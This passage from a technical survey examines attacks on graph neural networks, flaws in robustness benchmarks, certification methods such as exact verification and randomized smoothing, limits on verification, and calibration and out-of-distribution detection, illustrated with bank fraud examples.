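The team's own attack, L¹D-RND, uses neither gradients nor a surrogate model. For each change, it adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it samples some random nodes and links the target to the one with the most edges. To remove one, it samples some of the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values. Attacking 50 nodes on Cora with one change each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PRBCD.

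This simple attack is weak against an ordinary GCN. With five changes on Cora, it made the GCN misclassify 32.1% of the targets, about half of Nettack's 63.7%. But it was the strongest of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings with a defended model (three defences, three networks and five budgets). It led in 13 of the 15 settings with GRAND, the defence that trains on many randomly altered copies of the data. With three changes on Cora, it made GRAND misclassify 71.1% of the targets, compared with 39.9% for the next best attack. A tester who left out the simple attack would have concluded that GRAND withstood about 60% of attacks in the worst case, when the true figure is at most 29%.

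Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are built to resist carefully optimised attacks and are therefore vulnerable to simple ones. A simpler explanation is that the elaborate attacks optimised their changes against a surrogate, either a GCN or a simplified GCN, and those changes may do little to a model that works differently. Either way, if an elaborate attack harms a defence less than a near-random one does, the defence has not yet been tested with a serious search for damaging changes. The simple attack is not purely random, and it beat a version that picks edges at random in 84% of settings, and by 13.4 points on average against GRAND.

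### A graph too large for most attacks

The largest network in the benchmark is the arXiv citation network, with 169,343 papers. FGA and PGD store a number for every pair of nodes, or 28.7 billion numbers for this network. At four bytes each, these take up about 115 gigabytes, more than the 44 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics processors. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to find a single change for one target, so 50 targets would take more than 17 hours.

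Only SGA, PRBCD and the simple attack finished within the limit of 120 hours per job, and only against two ordinary GNNs. There was one split, so each figure averages 150 attacks. With five changes per node, SGA made the GCN misclassify 58.7% of the target nodes, compared with 39.3% for PRBCD and 36.7% for the simple attack. SGA was only average on the small citation networks, so the stronger attacks might have caused more errors here if they had finished. A large graph can look safer than a small one only because fewer attacks have been tried on it, and a bank's payment graph may be many times larger than this one.

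### A perfect score from ignoring the graph

On Chameleon, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, all seven attacks on GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of 0.00% at every budget, for both evasion and poisoning. GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and Ngo and colleagues found that it had removed every edge in the network. Linked pages there mostly differ, so the defence discarded the original links along with any that an attacker added, leaving a model that classifies each page from its own features alone.

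Such a score is not enough to distinguish a good defence from a model that has stopped using the graph. Ngo and colleagues interpret low rates in two opposite ways. In the main text, they call RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs because it reduces most attack rates to about 2%. In the appendix, they describe the difference between RUNG's 18.63% on homophilous graphs and its 1.47% on heterophilous graphs as a decline in the defence.

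Other suspicious figures in the benchmark don't seem to reflect robustness. On Squirrel, another heterophilous network, GNNGuard misclassified exactly 35.73% of target nodes under each of four attacks, whether the attack made one change or five. A real attack should cause more errors with a larger budget, so the changes may not be the cause of these errors. On PubMed, FGA and PGD caused the NoisyGNN defence to misclassify 0.00% of targets at every budget, while Nettack reached 60.5% with five changes. This suggests that FGA and PGD didn't work properly against this model.

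Clean accuracy, measured on the unaltered graph, shows how much accuracy a defence gives up for stability. The misclassification rate doesn't show this, because it covers only the nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack. A model that classifies 20 of 100 nodes correctly and keeps all 20 under attack scores better on this rate than one that classifies 90 correctly and keeps 80.

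The two measures can be combined. If a model has clean accuracy a, an attack succeeds on a share m of the nodes it gets right, and attackers target a random share q of all nodes, then

accuracy in use = a × (1 − q × m).

A model that ignores the edges has m = 0 for attacks on edges, so its accuracy stays at its clean level, a₀. A GNN is the better choice as long as

q < (1 − a₀/a) / m.

Suppose a GNN is 65% accurate on clean data and an attack succeeds on 60% of the nodes it classifies correctly. If a model without edges is 45% accurate, the GNN is more accurate until attackers target about 51% of all nodes. If the model without edges is 60% accurate, the GNN loses its advantage at about 13%. A buyer needs both models' accuracies and the attack's success rate, which should be measured on randomly chosen targets. For GNNGuard on Chameleon, this comparison would show whether the defence has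 any advantage over a simpler model without edges.

### GNNGuard under three kinds of test

The design performed very well in its first tests. In *GNNGuard*, Zhang and Zitnik (2020) tested it against influence attacks, which alter a target's surroundings rather than its own edges. It outperformed other leading defences by 8.77% on average across five GNN designs and four datasets. In one case on Cora, an attack reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%, and GNNGuard raised it to 66.5%.

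These results include the undefended model's clean accuracy, which shows the size of the recovery, but not GNNGuard's own clean accuracy. In one case on Citeseer, GNNGuard was 73.5% accurate under attack, higher than the undefended model's 71.6% without an attack. Part of GNNGuard's advantage there may come from being a better classifier on that network rather than from resisting attacks.

Six years later, GNNGuard was also the best defence on homophilous graphs in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. It misclassified 5.5% of targets when attacks made one change and 17.6% when they made five, averaged over evasion and poisoning. This rise shows that GNNGuard still used some of the edges, unlike on Chameleon. The table below also includes the adaptive test by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

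| Test | What the attacker aims at | Result for GNNGuard | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zitnik | The target's surroundings, without allowing for the defence | 66.5% accuracy in one case on Cora, against 41.0% undefended | It blocks much of the damage from indirect attacks that ignore it |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | GNNGuard itself, with full knowledge | Much of its advantage disappears | An attacker who knows the defence can get around it |
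| Ngo and colleagues | A GCN or simplified GCN | 5.5% misclassified after one change | Small attacks designed for another model rarely work on homophilous graphs |

The difference probably comes from the kind of edge each attacker adds. On a homophilous graph, the most damaging edge for a GCN usually joins two dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard gives such edges little weight. An attacker who computes changes on a GCN therefore chooses the edges that GNNGuard is best at filtering out. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for harmful edges between nodes similar enough to pass it. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with fake nodes, where defences that rely on dissimilarity failed once the attack had to keep homophily high.

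The new benchmark doesn't contradict this, because the only defences that Ngo and colleagues attacked directly were ElasticGNN and RobustGCN.

A bank could use the 5.5% as an estimate for fraudsters who don't know which defence it runs, can make only one change, and target accounts like the 50 in the test. If the bank publishes that it uses GNNGuard, or a former employee reveals this, the adaptive result becomes the relevant one.

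## Proving that no allowed change alters a prediction

GNNGuard's results all come from tests against attacks, so a better attack could still lower them. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated perturbation set alters a particular prediction, so no later attack can overturn it.

If the set of allowed changes is small enough, a tester can prove this by checking every one. In the toy graph, with one round of message passing and at most one edge added or removed, there are six altered graphs. C and D keep their labels on all six, so both predictions have a certificate. A has none because changing the edge A–D changes its label. B has none either, since its score drops to 0.4 if it loses its link to A or gains one to D. Checking every case also works for line outages in the 118-bus power grid, but not for five changed links in Cora-ML. For larger sets, a proof has to cover many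 graphs at once.

### A lower bound to set beside the attack's upper bound

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test nodes whose predictions are correct and have a certificate for that budget. If the right answers stay the same throughout the perturbation set, then

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

Suppose a bank tests 1,000 accounts with a budget of three new payments each. The model labels 860 of them correctly before any attack. An attack flips 190 of those, leaving 670, and a certificate proves that no allowed change can flip 520 of the 670. The worst-case accuracy is therefore between 52% and 67%. The gap comes from the remaining 150 accounts, for which nobody has found a harmful change or proved that none exists. A stronger attack would lower the upper figure, and a tighter proof would raise the lower one.

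In *Robustness analysis of graph-based machine learning*, Kenlay (2022) describes a successful attack as an upper bound on an input's distance from the decision boundary, and a certificate as a lower bound. If an attack flips an account's label with six payments and a certificate proves that two or fewer cannot flip it, the smallest number that can is between three and six.

Most certification methods are incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. A complete method settles every case if it has enough time, and the two bounds are then equal.

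### Bounding a network's outputs

One family of methods looks for the lowest margin that any allowed graph can produce. For a predicted class c* and a rival class c, this is

m = the minimum, over all graphs G′ in P(G), of [score of c* on G′ − score of c on G′].

If m is positive for every rival class, the prediction has a certificate. Any allowed graph with a negative margin is a successful attack.

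Suppose a network adds up contributions from an account's neighbours and labels the account fraudulent if the total is above zero. The current neighbours contribute 3, 2 and −1, so the total is 4. Three other accounts would contribute −2, −2 and −1 if they became neighbours. A crude bound that ignores the attacker's budget drops every positive contribution and includes every negative one, which gives −6, too low to certify the label. If the budget allows only one change, the worst choice is to remove the neighbour that contributes 3. The total is then still 1, so the label is certified against any single change.

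With several layers, even a bound that respects the budget becomes loose. The method computes the lowest possible value for each neighbour separately, as if the attacker had used the whole budget on that neighbour. The sum of these values therefore describes a graph with more changes than the budget allows. This is a relaxation, which replaces the real set of possibilities with a larger one that is easier to search. A margin that stays positive over the larger set also stays positive over the real one, so the certificates are valid, but some safe predictions remain uncertified.

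Exact optimisation removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, represent every possible edge by a variable that is 0 or 1, and use another such variable for each network unit that can switch on or off. A solver first assumes that an edge is present, then that it is absent, and bounds the margin in each case. It discards cases with a positive bound and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left, which proves that no allowed change alters the prediction, or when it finds a graph with a negative margin. Their method tightens the bounds by counting how much of the budget an attacker has left around each node. This made one solver about three times faster on graph classification.

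They tested GraphSAGE networks with two layers on the citation networks and three on ENZYMES, a collection of protein graphs.

| Dataset | Allowed changes | Predictions found robust |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2,708 nodes | Delete up to 10 links, at most 5 per node | 2,223 (82.1%) |
| CiteSeer, 3,312 nodes | Delete up to 10 links, at most 5 per node | 2,917 (88.1%) |
| ENZYMES, 600 graphs with 33 nodes on average | Add or delete up to 1% of links, with a strict limit per node | 453 (75.5%) |

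The citation cases took about a tenth of a second each. On ENZYMES, with budgets from 1% to 10% and the strictest per-node limit, the best solver settled 5,895 of 5,915 cases within two hours each, so the upper and lower bounds are almost equal.

The shares overstate robustness because the solver checked only one rival class for each prediction. Cora has seven classes, so a paper counted as robust might still flip to one of the other five. The 82.1% is therefore an upper limit on the share that a full check would certify.

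The share of robust cases on ENZYMES also depends heavily on the limit per node. In the strictest setting, the best-connected nodes of a graph could gain or lose up to two links, nodes with one link fewer could change one, and all other nodes none. Across the ten budgets, 60% of the cases were robust. The share fell to 27% when Hojny and colleagues relaxed the limit by one link, and to 10% when they relaxed it by two. On MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules with only two classes, the share was below 4% in all three settings. A low share may be appropriate there, since a molecule with a different bond is usually a different substance.

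### Edges that may or may not exist

In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff define the perturbation set by a list of uncertain edges instead of a budget. This suits a power grid in which an attacker has access to a few known lines. If k edges are uncertain, there are 2^k possible graphs. The method covers all of them by letting the weight of each uncertain edge take any value from 0 to 1. It also lets the node features vary within a small range, and computes a region that contains every output the network could give. If the region lies entirely within one class, the prediction has a certificate.

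The region is hard to keep small. For example, three nodes, 1, 2 and 3, might all be linked to one another, with the edge 1–3 uncertain. A GCN weights the message between nodes u and v by 1/√(d_u d_v), where d is a node's number of edges plus one. With the edge in place, node 1's messages to nodes 2 and 3 both have a weight of 1/√(3 × 3) = 0.33. Without it, the weight to node 3 is zero, and the weight to node 2 rises to 1/√(2 × 3) = 0.41. Simple interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each weight, without tracking that both depend on the same edge, so it also allows the impossible pair of 0.41 to node 2 and 0.33 to node 3. Over several layers, such combinations make the region too large to be useful. Ladner and colleagues avoid most of this by writing each quantity as a polynomial in shared variables, one of which stands for the edge 1–3.

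With nine uncertain edges, the method took 96% less time than checking all 512 graphs. The size of the calculation can grow with the cube of the number of uncertain edges in every round of message passing, so the method is practical only for networks with few rounds.

They tested GCNs on ENZYMES, on a set of protein graphs with up to 238 nodes, and on single nodes in Cora, with up to 5% of the edges uncertain. They drew 50 cases for each experiment and plotted the share they verified. For the two protein collections, they also plotted an upper limit from attacks, which shows how many cases remain undecided. They verified more of the larger protein graphs than of the ENZYMES graphs, and described the rates on Cora as high.

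### Voting over randomly altered graphs

In randomized smoothing, a tester makes thousands of randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the network on each one, and takes the most common answer as the prediction. If a large enough majority of the copies give that answer, a few deliberate changes to the graph can't alter the prediction. This holds whatever the network does internally, so the tester doesn't need to analyse its layers.

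*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapted this idea to sparse graphs, in which only a tiny fraction of the possible edges exist. Earlier methods flipped every entry with the same probability. On Cora-ML, where nodes have six edges on average, a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, making the original graph unrecognisable. The paper's method instead deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with a much smaller probability p₊.

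The guarantee is easiest to work out when p₊ is zero, so that the noise only deletes edges. Suppose p₋ is 0.6, and the network labels an account fraudulent on 9,080 of 10,000 noisy copies. The tester can then be 99% confident that the network has at least a 90% chance of giving that label on a random noisy copy.

If a fraudster adds one edge, the noise deletes it again in 60% of the copies. Those copies look exactly like noisy copies of the original graph, so the model still classifies at least 90% of them as "fraudulent". The tester has no information about the other 40% and assumes that the model classifies them all as "honest". At least 0.6 × 90% = 54% of all copies are therefore still classified as "fraudulent", which is a majority.

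If the fraudster deletes one edge, it is missing from every copy. It was already missing from 60% of the original copies. In the worst case, all of the "honest" votes, 10% of the total, came from those copies, which leaves (60 − 10)/60 = 83% for "fraudulent". For k changed edges and an original vote share v, the guaranteed shares are

after additions: v × p₋^k

after deletions: (v − 1 + p₋^k) / p₋^k

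| Edges changed | Guaranteed share after additions | Guaranteed share after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 83% |
| 2 | 32% | 72% |
| 3 | 19% | 54% |
| 4 | 12% | 23% |

The account's certificate covers one added edge or three deleted ones. More noise would help against additions if the vote share stayed the same, but the share usually falls because the network receives less of the graph.

When p₊ isn't zero, the noise can also recreate an edge that the fraudster deleted. Bojchevski and colleagues then sort all possible noisy graphs into groups according to q, the number of the fraudster's changes on which the noise flipped the original graph's entry. If the fraudster adds r_a edges and deletes r_d, there are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. Every noisy graph in a group is

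[p₊/(1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) × [p₋/(1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a)

times as likely to come from the original graph as from the altered one. To find the worst case, the method assigns the known "fraudulent" votes to the groups where this ratio is highest, since those contribute least after the alteration.

Separate probabilities make a large difference. For changes to a GCN's node features, the table shows the largest number of deletions or additions certified, averaged over nodes.

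| p₊ | p₋ | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The main experiments used three GNN designs on Cora-ML (2,995 nodes in this version) and PubMed (19,717 nodes). Certifying all of a GCN's test nodes on Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. Changes to edges were harder to certify against than changes to features, and added edges were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the designs is really robust, especially against changes to the graph's structure. GAT did best when features changed, while APPNP, which spreads predictions along the edges, did best when edges changed.

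Ladner and colleagues object that smoothing gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it cannot be used directly where safety must be guaranteed. With 99% confidence per node, about five of 500 certificates could be wrong. But the confidence can be raised with little effect on the guarantee. If 90.8% of the votes from a million copies are "fraudulent", raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% lowers the guaranteed share only from 90.73% to 90.66%. A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers the vote, not the network itself. If a bank certifies the vote but deploys the plain network because it needs thousands of times less computation, the deployed network's predictions have no guarantee.

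Smoothing also works for whole graphs. Kenlay's version uses different amounts of noise in different parts of a graph, so it can certify each part against a different number of changes.

### One altered graph for every node

The certificates so far treat each prediction separately. In the toy graph, one change can flip the prediction for A and another can flip the prediction for B, so only C and D have certificates and the certified accuracy is 50%. But no single change flips both. Adding A–D flips only A, while adding B–D or removing A–B flips only B. An attacker who must choose one altered graph can therefore make at most one of the four predictions wrong, so the accuracy for the whole graph is never below 75%.

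A collective certificate takes account of this. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, start with a certificate for each node, which gives the smallest number of changes p_n that it doesn't cover. They then calculate how many predictions an attacker could break by distributing a limited budget over the graph:

maximise the number of broken predictions, subject to

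- at least p_n changes within reach of every node n whose prediction breaks
- total changes ≤ budget.

In a two-layer network, a change can affect a node's prediction only if it is within two steps of that node. Suppose ten accounts are far apart, each has p_n = 2, and the attacker can make four changes. Counting separate certificates guarantees none of the ten predictions, because four changes are more than any account's certificate covers. The collective calculation guarantees at least eight, because the attacker can break at most two.

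For large graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues let the attacker make fractional changes, which turns the problem into a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. This gives the attacker extra freedom, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

For a smoothed two-layer GCN on Citeseer (2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges), the average certifiable budget for deletions of node features rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average gives more weight to budgets at which a larger share of nodes has a certificate. With single-node certificates based on relaxation, and at most 21 added features per node, the average rose from 17.12 to 971.36. On Cora-ML, limiting the attacker to one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified share of nodes at a total budget of 1,000 deletions.

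A certifiable budget of 352 changes covers the whole network, or about one deletion for every six papers, so it doesn't mean that a typical paper withstands 352 changes. It limits how many predictions can fail but doesn't show which ones. A fraudster could use the entire budget on his own account, so a bank still needs single-node certificates.

The improvement also disappears when the attacker can add edges. One new edge can bring any node within reach of any other, so the method must treat every change as one that could affect every prediction. Adding edges is more relevant for payments and network traffic, although Schuchardt and colleagues write that it is less relevant in practice. The toy graph has a collective advantage even with additions, so the limitation comes from this method, and better ones may overcome it.

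### Altered training data

All of these certificates are for evasion attacks. Against poisoning, a proof has to cover every network that training could have produced.

Voting can also help prove that a prediction will hold. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents PGNNCert, which divides the training graphs into subgraphs and sorts them into groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that the data can't change. It trains one classifier per group and takes a majority vote. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 that an account is fraudulent, and each altered payment affects only one group. Nine altered payments can shift the vote to 26 to 24 at most, so the prediction stands however the attacker changed them, but a tenth could produce a tie.

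The guarantee is deterministic, so it has no sampling error, and it covers changes to nodes, features and edges in both node and graph classification. The method probably lowers accuracy, because each classifier learns from only part of the data and dividing the data removes edges that might have been informative.

Attackers may also corrupt only the labels, for example by getting known frauds recorded as honest. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses this for single networks and for voting systems. It cites exact certificates that Sabanayagam and colleagues published for GNNs in 2025. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also covers backdoors, where an attacker plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen prediction.

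### Claims about every possible graph

A certificate for one account covers only altered versions of one graph. Regulators and engineers may want broader guarantees, such as a proof that a model never labels a molecule containing a certain toxic group as harmless. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide every claim of this general kind.

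Sälzer and Lange's proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in every case. The puzzle gives a set of pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (ba, a). The task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. Here, the first pair followed by the second gives "aba" both times. Some sets of pairs have no solution, and a search may never end because the sequence can be any length. Sälzer and Lange show how to turn any such puzzle into a GNN that gives a particular output on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could verify every such GNN would therefore solve every puzzle, which is impossible.

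The impossibility result applies to models that classify whole graphs, and it requires graphs of unlimited size, with enough edges per node and sufficiently expressive features. The paper also proves that verification is possible for node classification when the number of edges per node is limited. With two layers and at most three edges per node, a prediction depends on at most ten nodes. These can be connected in only finitely many ways, and each way leaves a verification problem for an ordinary neural network. The impossibility result also doesn't affect certificates that cover a fixed budget of changes to a given graph, because they involve graphs of limited size.

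Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which changes the problem again. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) studies GNNs that store each number in a fixed number of bits. These GNNs also have a global readout, meaning that each node receives a sum over the entire graph in every layer. One of the paper's examples is verifying that a model classifies any power plant serving over a thousand users as essential.

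| Graphs covered by the claim | Model | Difficulty of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, limited degree | Node classifier, exact numbers | Possible |
| Any size | Graph classifier, exact numbers | Impossible in general |
| Any size | Limited precision, no readout | PSPACE-complete |
| Any size | Limited precision, with readout | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Up to a given number of nodes | Limited precision, with readout | NP-complete |

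The last two entries become the corresponding "co" classes when the task is to prove that a claim always holds rather than to find an example. PSPACE problems need memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. NEXPTIME-complete problems are provably harder than those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A readout makes verification harder because it lets every node influence every other, so examining small neighbourhoods is no longer enough.

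Limited precision is a realistic assumption, because when Chernobrovkin and colleagues converted trained networks to 8-bit weights, accuracy generally changed by no more than one percentage point. They also prove that verification is NEXPTIME-complete for networks that use whole numbers and a truncated activation function, which limits each unit's output to between 0 and 1. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states that verification with this activation function and a readout is undecidable. Both results can be true only if their assumptions differ, for example about which numbers or graphs are allowed, so anyone who relies on either needs to check those assumptions.

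These classifications describe the hardest cases, and ordinary cases may be easy. Hojny and colleagues' exact method can also take exponential time, but it settled every citation case almost instantly.

### Valid proofs of unhelpful claims

A certificate's relevance depends on which changes its perturbation set includes. The 82.1% on Cora covers deleted links, so a similar result for a payment graph would not cover the decoy payment from A to D, which is an added link. Because additions are the hardest changes to certify, researchers have an incentive to report results for deletions. Attackers can also target the certificates, as *EvA* does by altering a graph so that fewer predictions can be certified.

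Many papers, including those by Hojny and colleagues and by Schuchardt and colleagues, report the share of predictions that have a certificate, whether or not those predictions are correct. A model that labels every account honest has a certificate for all of its predictions but catches no fraud. If 82% of a model's predictions have certificates and 80% are correct, its certified accuracy, the share that are both certified and correct, could be anywhere between 62% and 80%. Reporting certified accuracy would remove this uncertainty and require no further proofs.

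A larger certified budget isn't always better either. In the earlier CSBM example, a node with four links most likely belonged to the other class after three misleading links were added. A certificate for those three additions would prove that the model is over-robust. An MLP has a certificate for any number of edge changes because it ignores edges. The Cora test comes close to requiring a model to do the same. Papers in Cora have two incoming links on average, and the test allows five deletions per node, so the attacker can usually remove all of them. A paper that passes a check against every rival class must then get the same label from its own text alone.

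Computer proofs also depend on the software working correctly. On MUTAG, in the strictest setting, Hojny and colleagues excluded 291 of 1,880 cases because the solvers gave inconsistent results. They had found a bug that made one solver report that some problems were unsolvable when another had solved them. After they changed the problems slightly to avoid the bug, the solver often returned answers that violated the constraints by more than the permitted rounding error. A bank that relies on a certificate should check it with a second solver and also run an attack on the certified accounts, because even one successful attack would reveal an error in the proof.

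## Detecting inputs on which the model should not be trusted

A system can be safer than its model's accuracy suggests if its warnings coincide with the model's failures and somebody can act on the warnings. Suppose a bank's fraud detector fails on 40% of camouflaged accounts, but gives a warning in three quarters of those failures. If an analyst then corrects the flagged errors, only 10% of camouflaged accounts get through. In the risk formula, P(failure | h) becomes the probability that the model fails without a warning.

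### Four measures on ten predictions

The table lists ten invented predictions in order of confidence, which is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. An unfamiliar account is one unlike those in the training data.

| Account | Confidence | Type | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Familiar | Right |
| 2 | 0.96 | Familiar | Right |
| 3 | 0.94 | Unfamiliar | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.92 | Familiar | Right |
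| 5 | 0.90 | Familiar | Right |
| 6 | 0.78 | Familiar | Right |
| 7 | 0.74 | Unfamiliar | Wrong |
| 8 | 0.70 | Familiar | Right |
| 9 | 0.66 | Familiar | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.62 | Unfamiliar | Right |

- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Accounts 1–5 have an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.80. Accounts 6–10 have 0.70 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.14 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.12.
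- AUROC is here the share of unfamiliar–familiar pairs in which the unfamiliar account has the lower confidence. That is 14 of the 21 pairs, or 0.67.
- The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of familiar accounts that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. With only three unfamiliar accounts, it has to catch all three, so it flags everything up to 0.94. That includes five of the seven familiar accounts, or 71%. Many papers swap the two groups, accepting 95% of familiar inputs and reporting the share of unfamiliar ones that slip through.
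- The error rate against the share of cases handled shows what deferral achieves. The model makes 30% errors if it handles all ten accounts, 25% if it handles the top eight, 20% with the top five and none with the top two. *AbstainGNN* (2026), which trains a GNN to withhold some predictions about whole graphs, calls these quantities risk and coverage.

Detecting unfamiliar accounts is different from detecting misclassified ones. Account 9 is familiar but misclassified, and account 10 is unfamiliar but correctly classified, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar accounts would miss the error on account 9 and refer the correct prediction on account 10.

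A low ECE isn't enough either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) includes a trivial model that gives the same probabilities to every worker in Tolokers2, a network of crowdsourcing workers. Its ECE was 0.000, compared with 0.079 for a GNN, but an analyst can't use it to decide which workers to check first.

### Confidence after the graph changes

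Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives how a change in homophily affects confidence. The derivation uses the CSBM with two classes and a simple GNN that averages over neighbours. If t is the model's output for a node, then

reported confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

actual accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−κt)).

The model is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1. If the share of same-class edges changes from h₀ to h₁,

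κ = [(2h₁ − 1)(1 + 4h₀(1 − h₀)ρ)] / [(2h₀ − 1)(1 + 4h₁(1 − h₁)ρ)],

where ρ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. With ρ = 1, a fall in homophily from 0.8 to 0.65 gives κ = 0.43, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 72% of the time. A rise to 0.9 gives κ = 1.61, and the same predictions are right 97% of the time.

The formula leaves out degree because it assumes that the change doesn't affect how many neighbours nodes have. For a fixed model, κ is proportional to a node's degree, since averaging over more neighbours removes more noise. A model that is well calibrated on average can therefore be overconfident about nodes with few neighbours. For example, a model calibrated for nodes with 80 neighbours has κ = 0.25 on nodes with 20, where its 90% confidence corresponds to 63% accuracy.

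The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a number T fitted on labelled data. The ideal T in this theory is 1/κ, but the bank can't compute it without labels from the changed graph. Bahi tested this on five real networks after adding noise to their features. The models averaged over neighbourhoods, and the table gives ECE over three splits.

| Network | No correction | T fitted before the change | T estimated without labels | Ideal T |
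|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| Tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| Minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| Questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

The method without labels did worse than no correction on all five networks. On Amazon-ratings, it estimated 81% accuracy when the true accuracy was 38%. The encouraging results in the last column require labels that a bank lacks. With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so analysts with time for 100 cases would see the same 100 as before.

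Bahi's theory predicts that feature noise can only cause overconfidence. As the noise grew on Roman-empire, confidence went from 7 points below accuracy to 57 points above it. Bahi writes that the gap never changed sign, but these figures show that it did. Calibration also worsened when Bahi rewired 75% of the edges in Minesweeper, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.07 to 0.14.

Another common remedy is to train several networks from different random starts and treat their disagreement as a warning. Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of five GNNs on eight datasets and found that the networks mostly agreed, even where they were wrong. Ensembling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on CiteSeer only from 0.142 to 0.141. The ensembles gave the correct classes less than 1% more probability than single networks did, while the gain in well-known image studies was about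 20%. The gains were no larger on two datasets with deliberately shifted test data.

### How doubt spreads along edges

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noisy or conflicting evidence, and more training examples would not remove it. Model uncertainty comes from training on too few similar cases. Wang and colleagues point out that message passing can spread uncertainty about one node's features or edges through the network.

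In the toy graph, suppose D's record is missing and its suspicion score could be anything from 0 to 1. After one round of message passing, C's score could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.60, on either side of the threshold, even though C's own record is complete. After a second round, B's score is uncertain too. A detector that used only each account's own features would flag D but not C.

Energy-based detection uses this spread. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, start from the raw scores z that a trained GNN gives to each class:

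energy = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

Low energy means strong evidence for at least one class. Ordinary confidence loses some of this information because it depends only on differences between scores. Raw scores of 5 and 3 give the same 88% confidence as scores of 1 and −1, but the energies are −5.13 and −1.13.

The method then blends each node's energy with its neighbours':

new energy = α × own energy + (1 − α) × average energy of neighbours.

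Wu and colleagues use two rounds with α = 0.5. Suppose a bank flags accounts with energies above −2. An account in a new fraud scheme has an energy of −2.4, too low to be flagged, but its neighbours belong to the same scheme and have energies of −1. One round raises the account's energy to −1.7, and the bank flags it. If an account with an energy of −1 has ordinary neighbours at −5, one round lowers its energy to −3, and the bank does not flag it. A fraudster could therefore use decoy payments to honest accounts to evade this detector as well as the classifier.

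The method works well when unfamiliar nodes link mainly to one another. When whole classes were left out of training, its AUROC was 0.928 on Cora, 0.974 on a network of Amazon products and 0.972 on a network of co-authors. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) ran the same kind of test on other networks, including four they describe as heterophilous. Their GNN gives each class a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

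| Network | Energy alone | Energy with neighbours | Probability ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.866 |
| Reddit2 | 0.439 | 0.620 | 0.673 |
| Chameleon (heterophilous) | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.777 |
| Squirrel (heterophilous) | 0.445 | 0.359 | 0.770 |
| arXiv (heterophilous) | 0.502 | 0.353 | 0.658 |
| Patents (heterophilous) | 0.433 | 0.274 | 0.708 |

Using neighbours' energies lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points on all four heterophilous networks. An AUROC of 0.274 is much worse than guessing, because the detector usually rates an unfamiliar node as more familiar than a familiar one. The last column is somewhat optimistic, because it shows the better of two uncertainty scores for each network, and a bank wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

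### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

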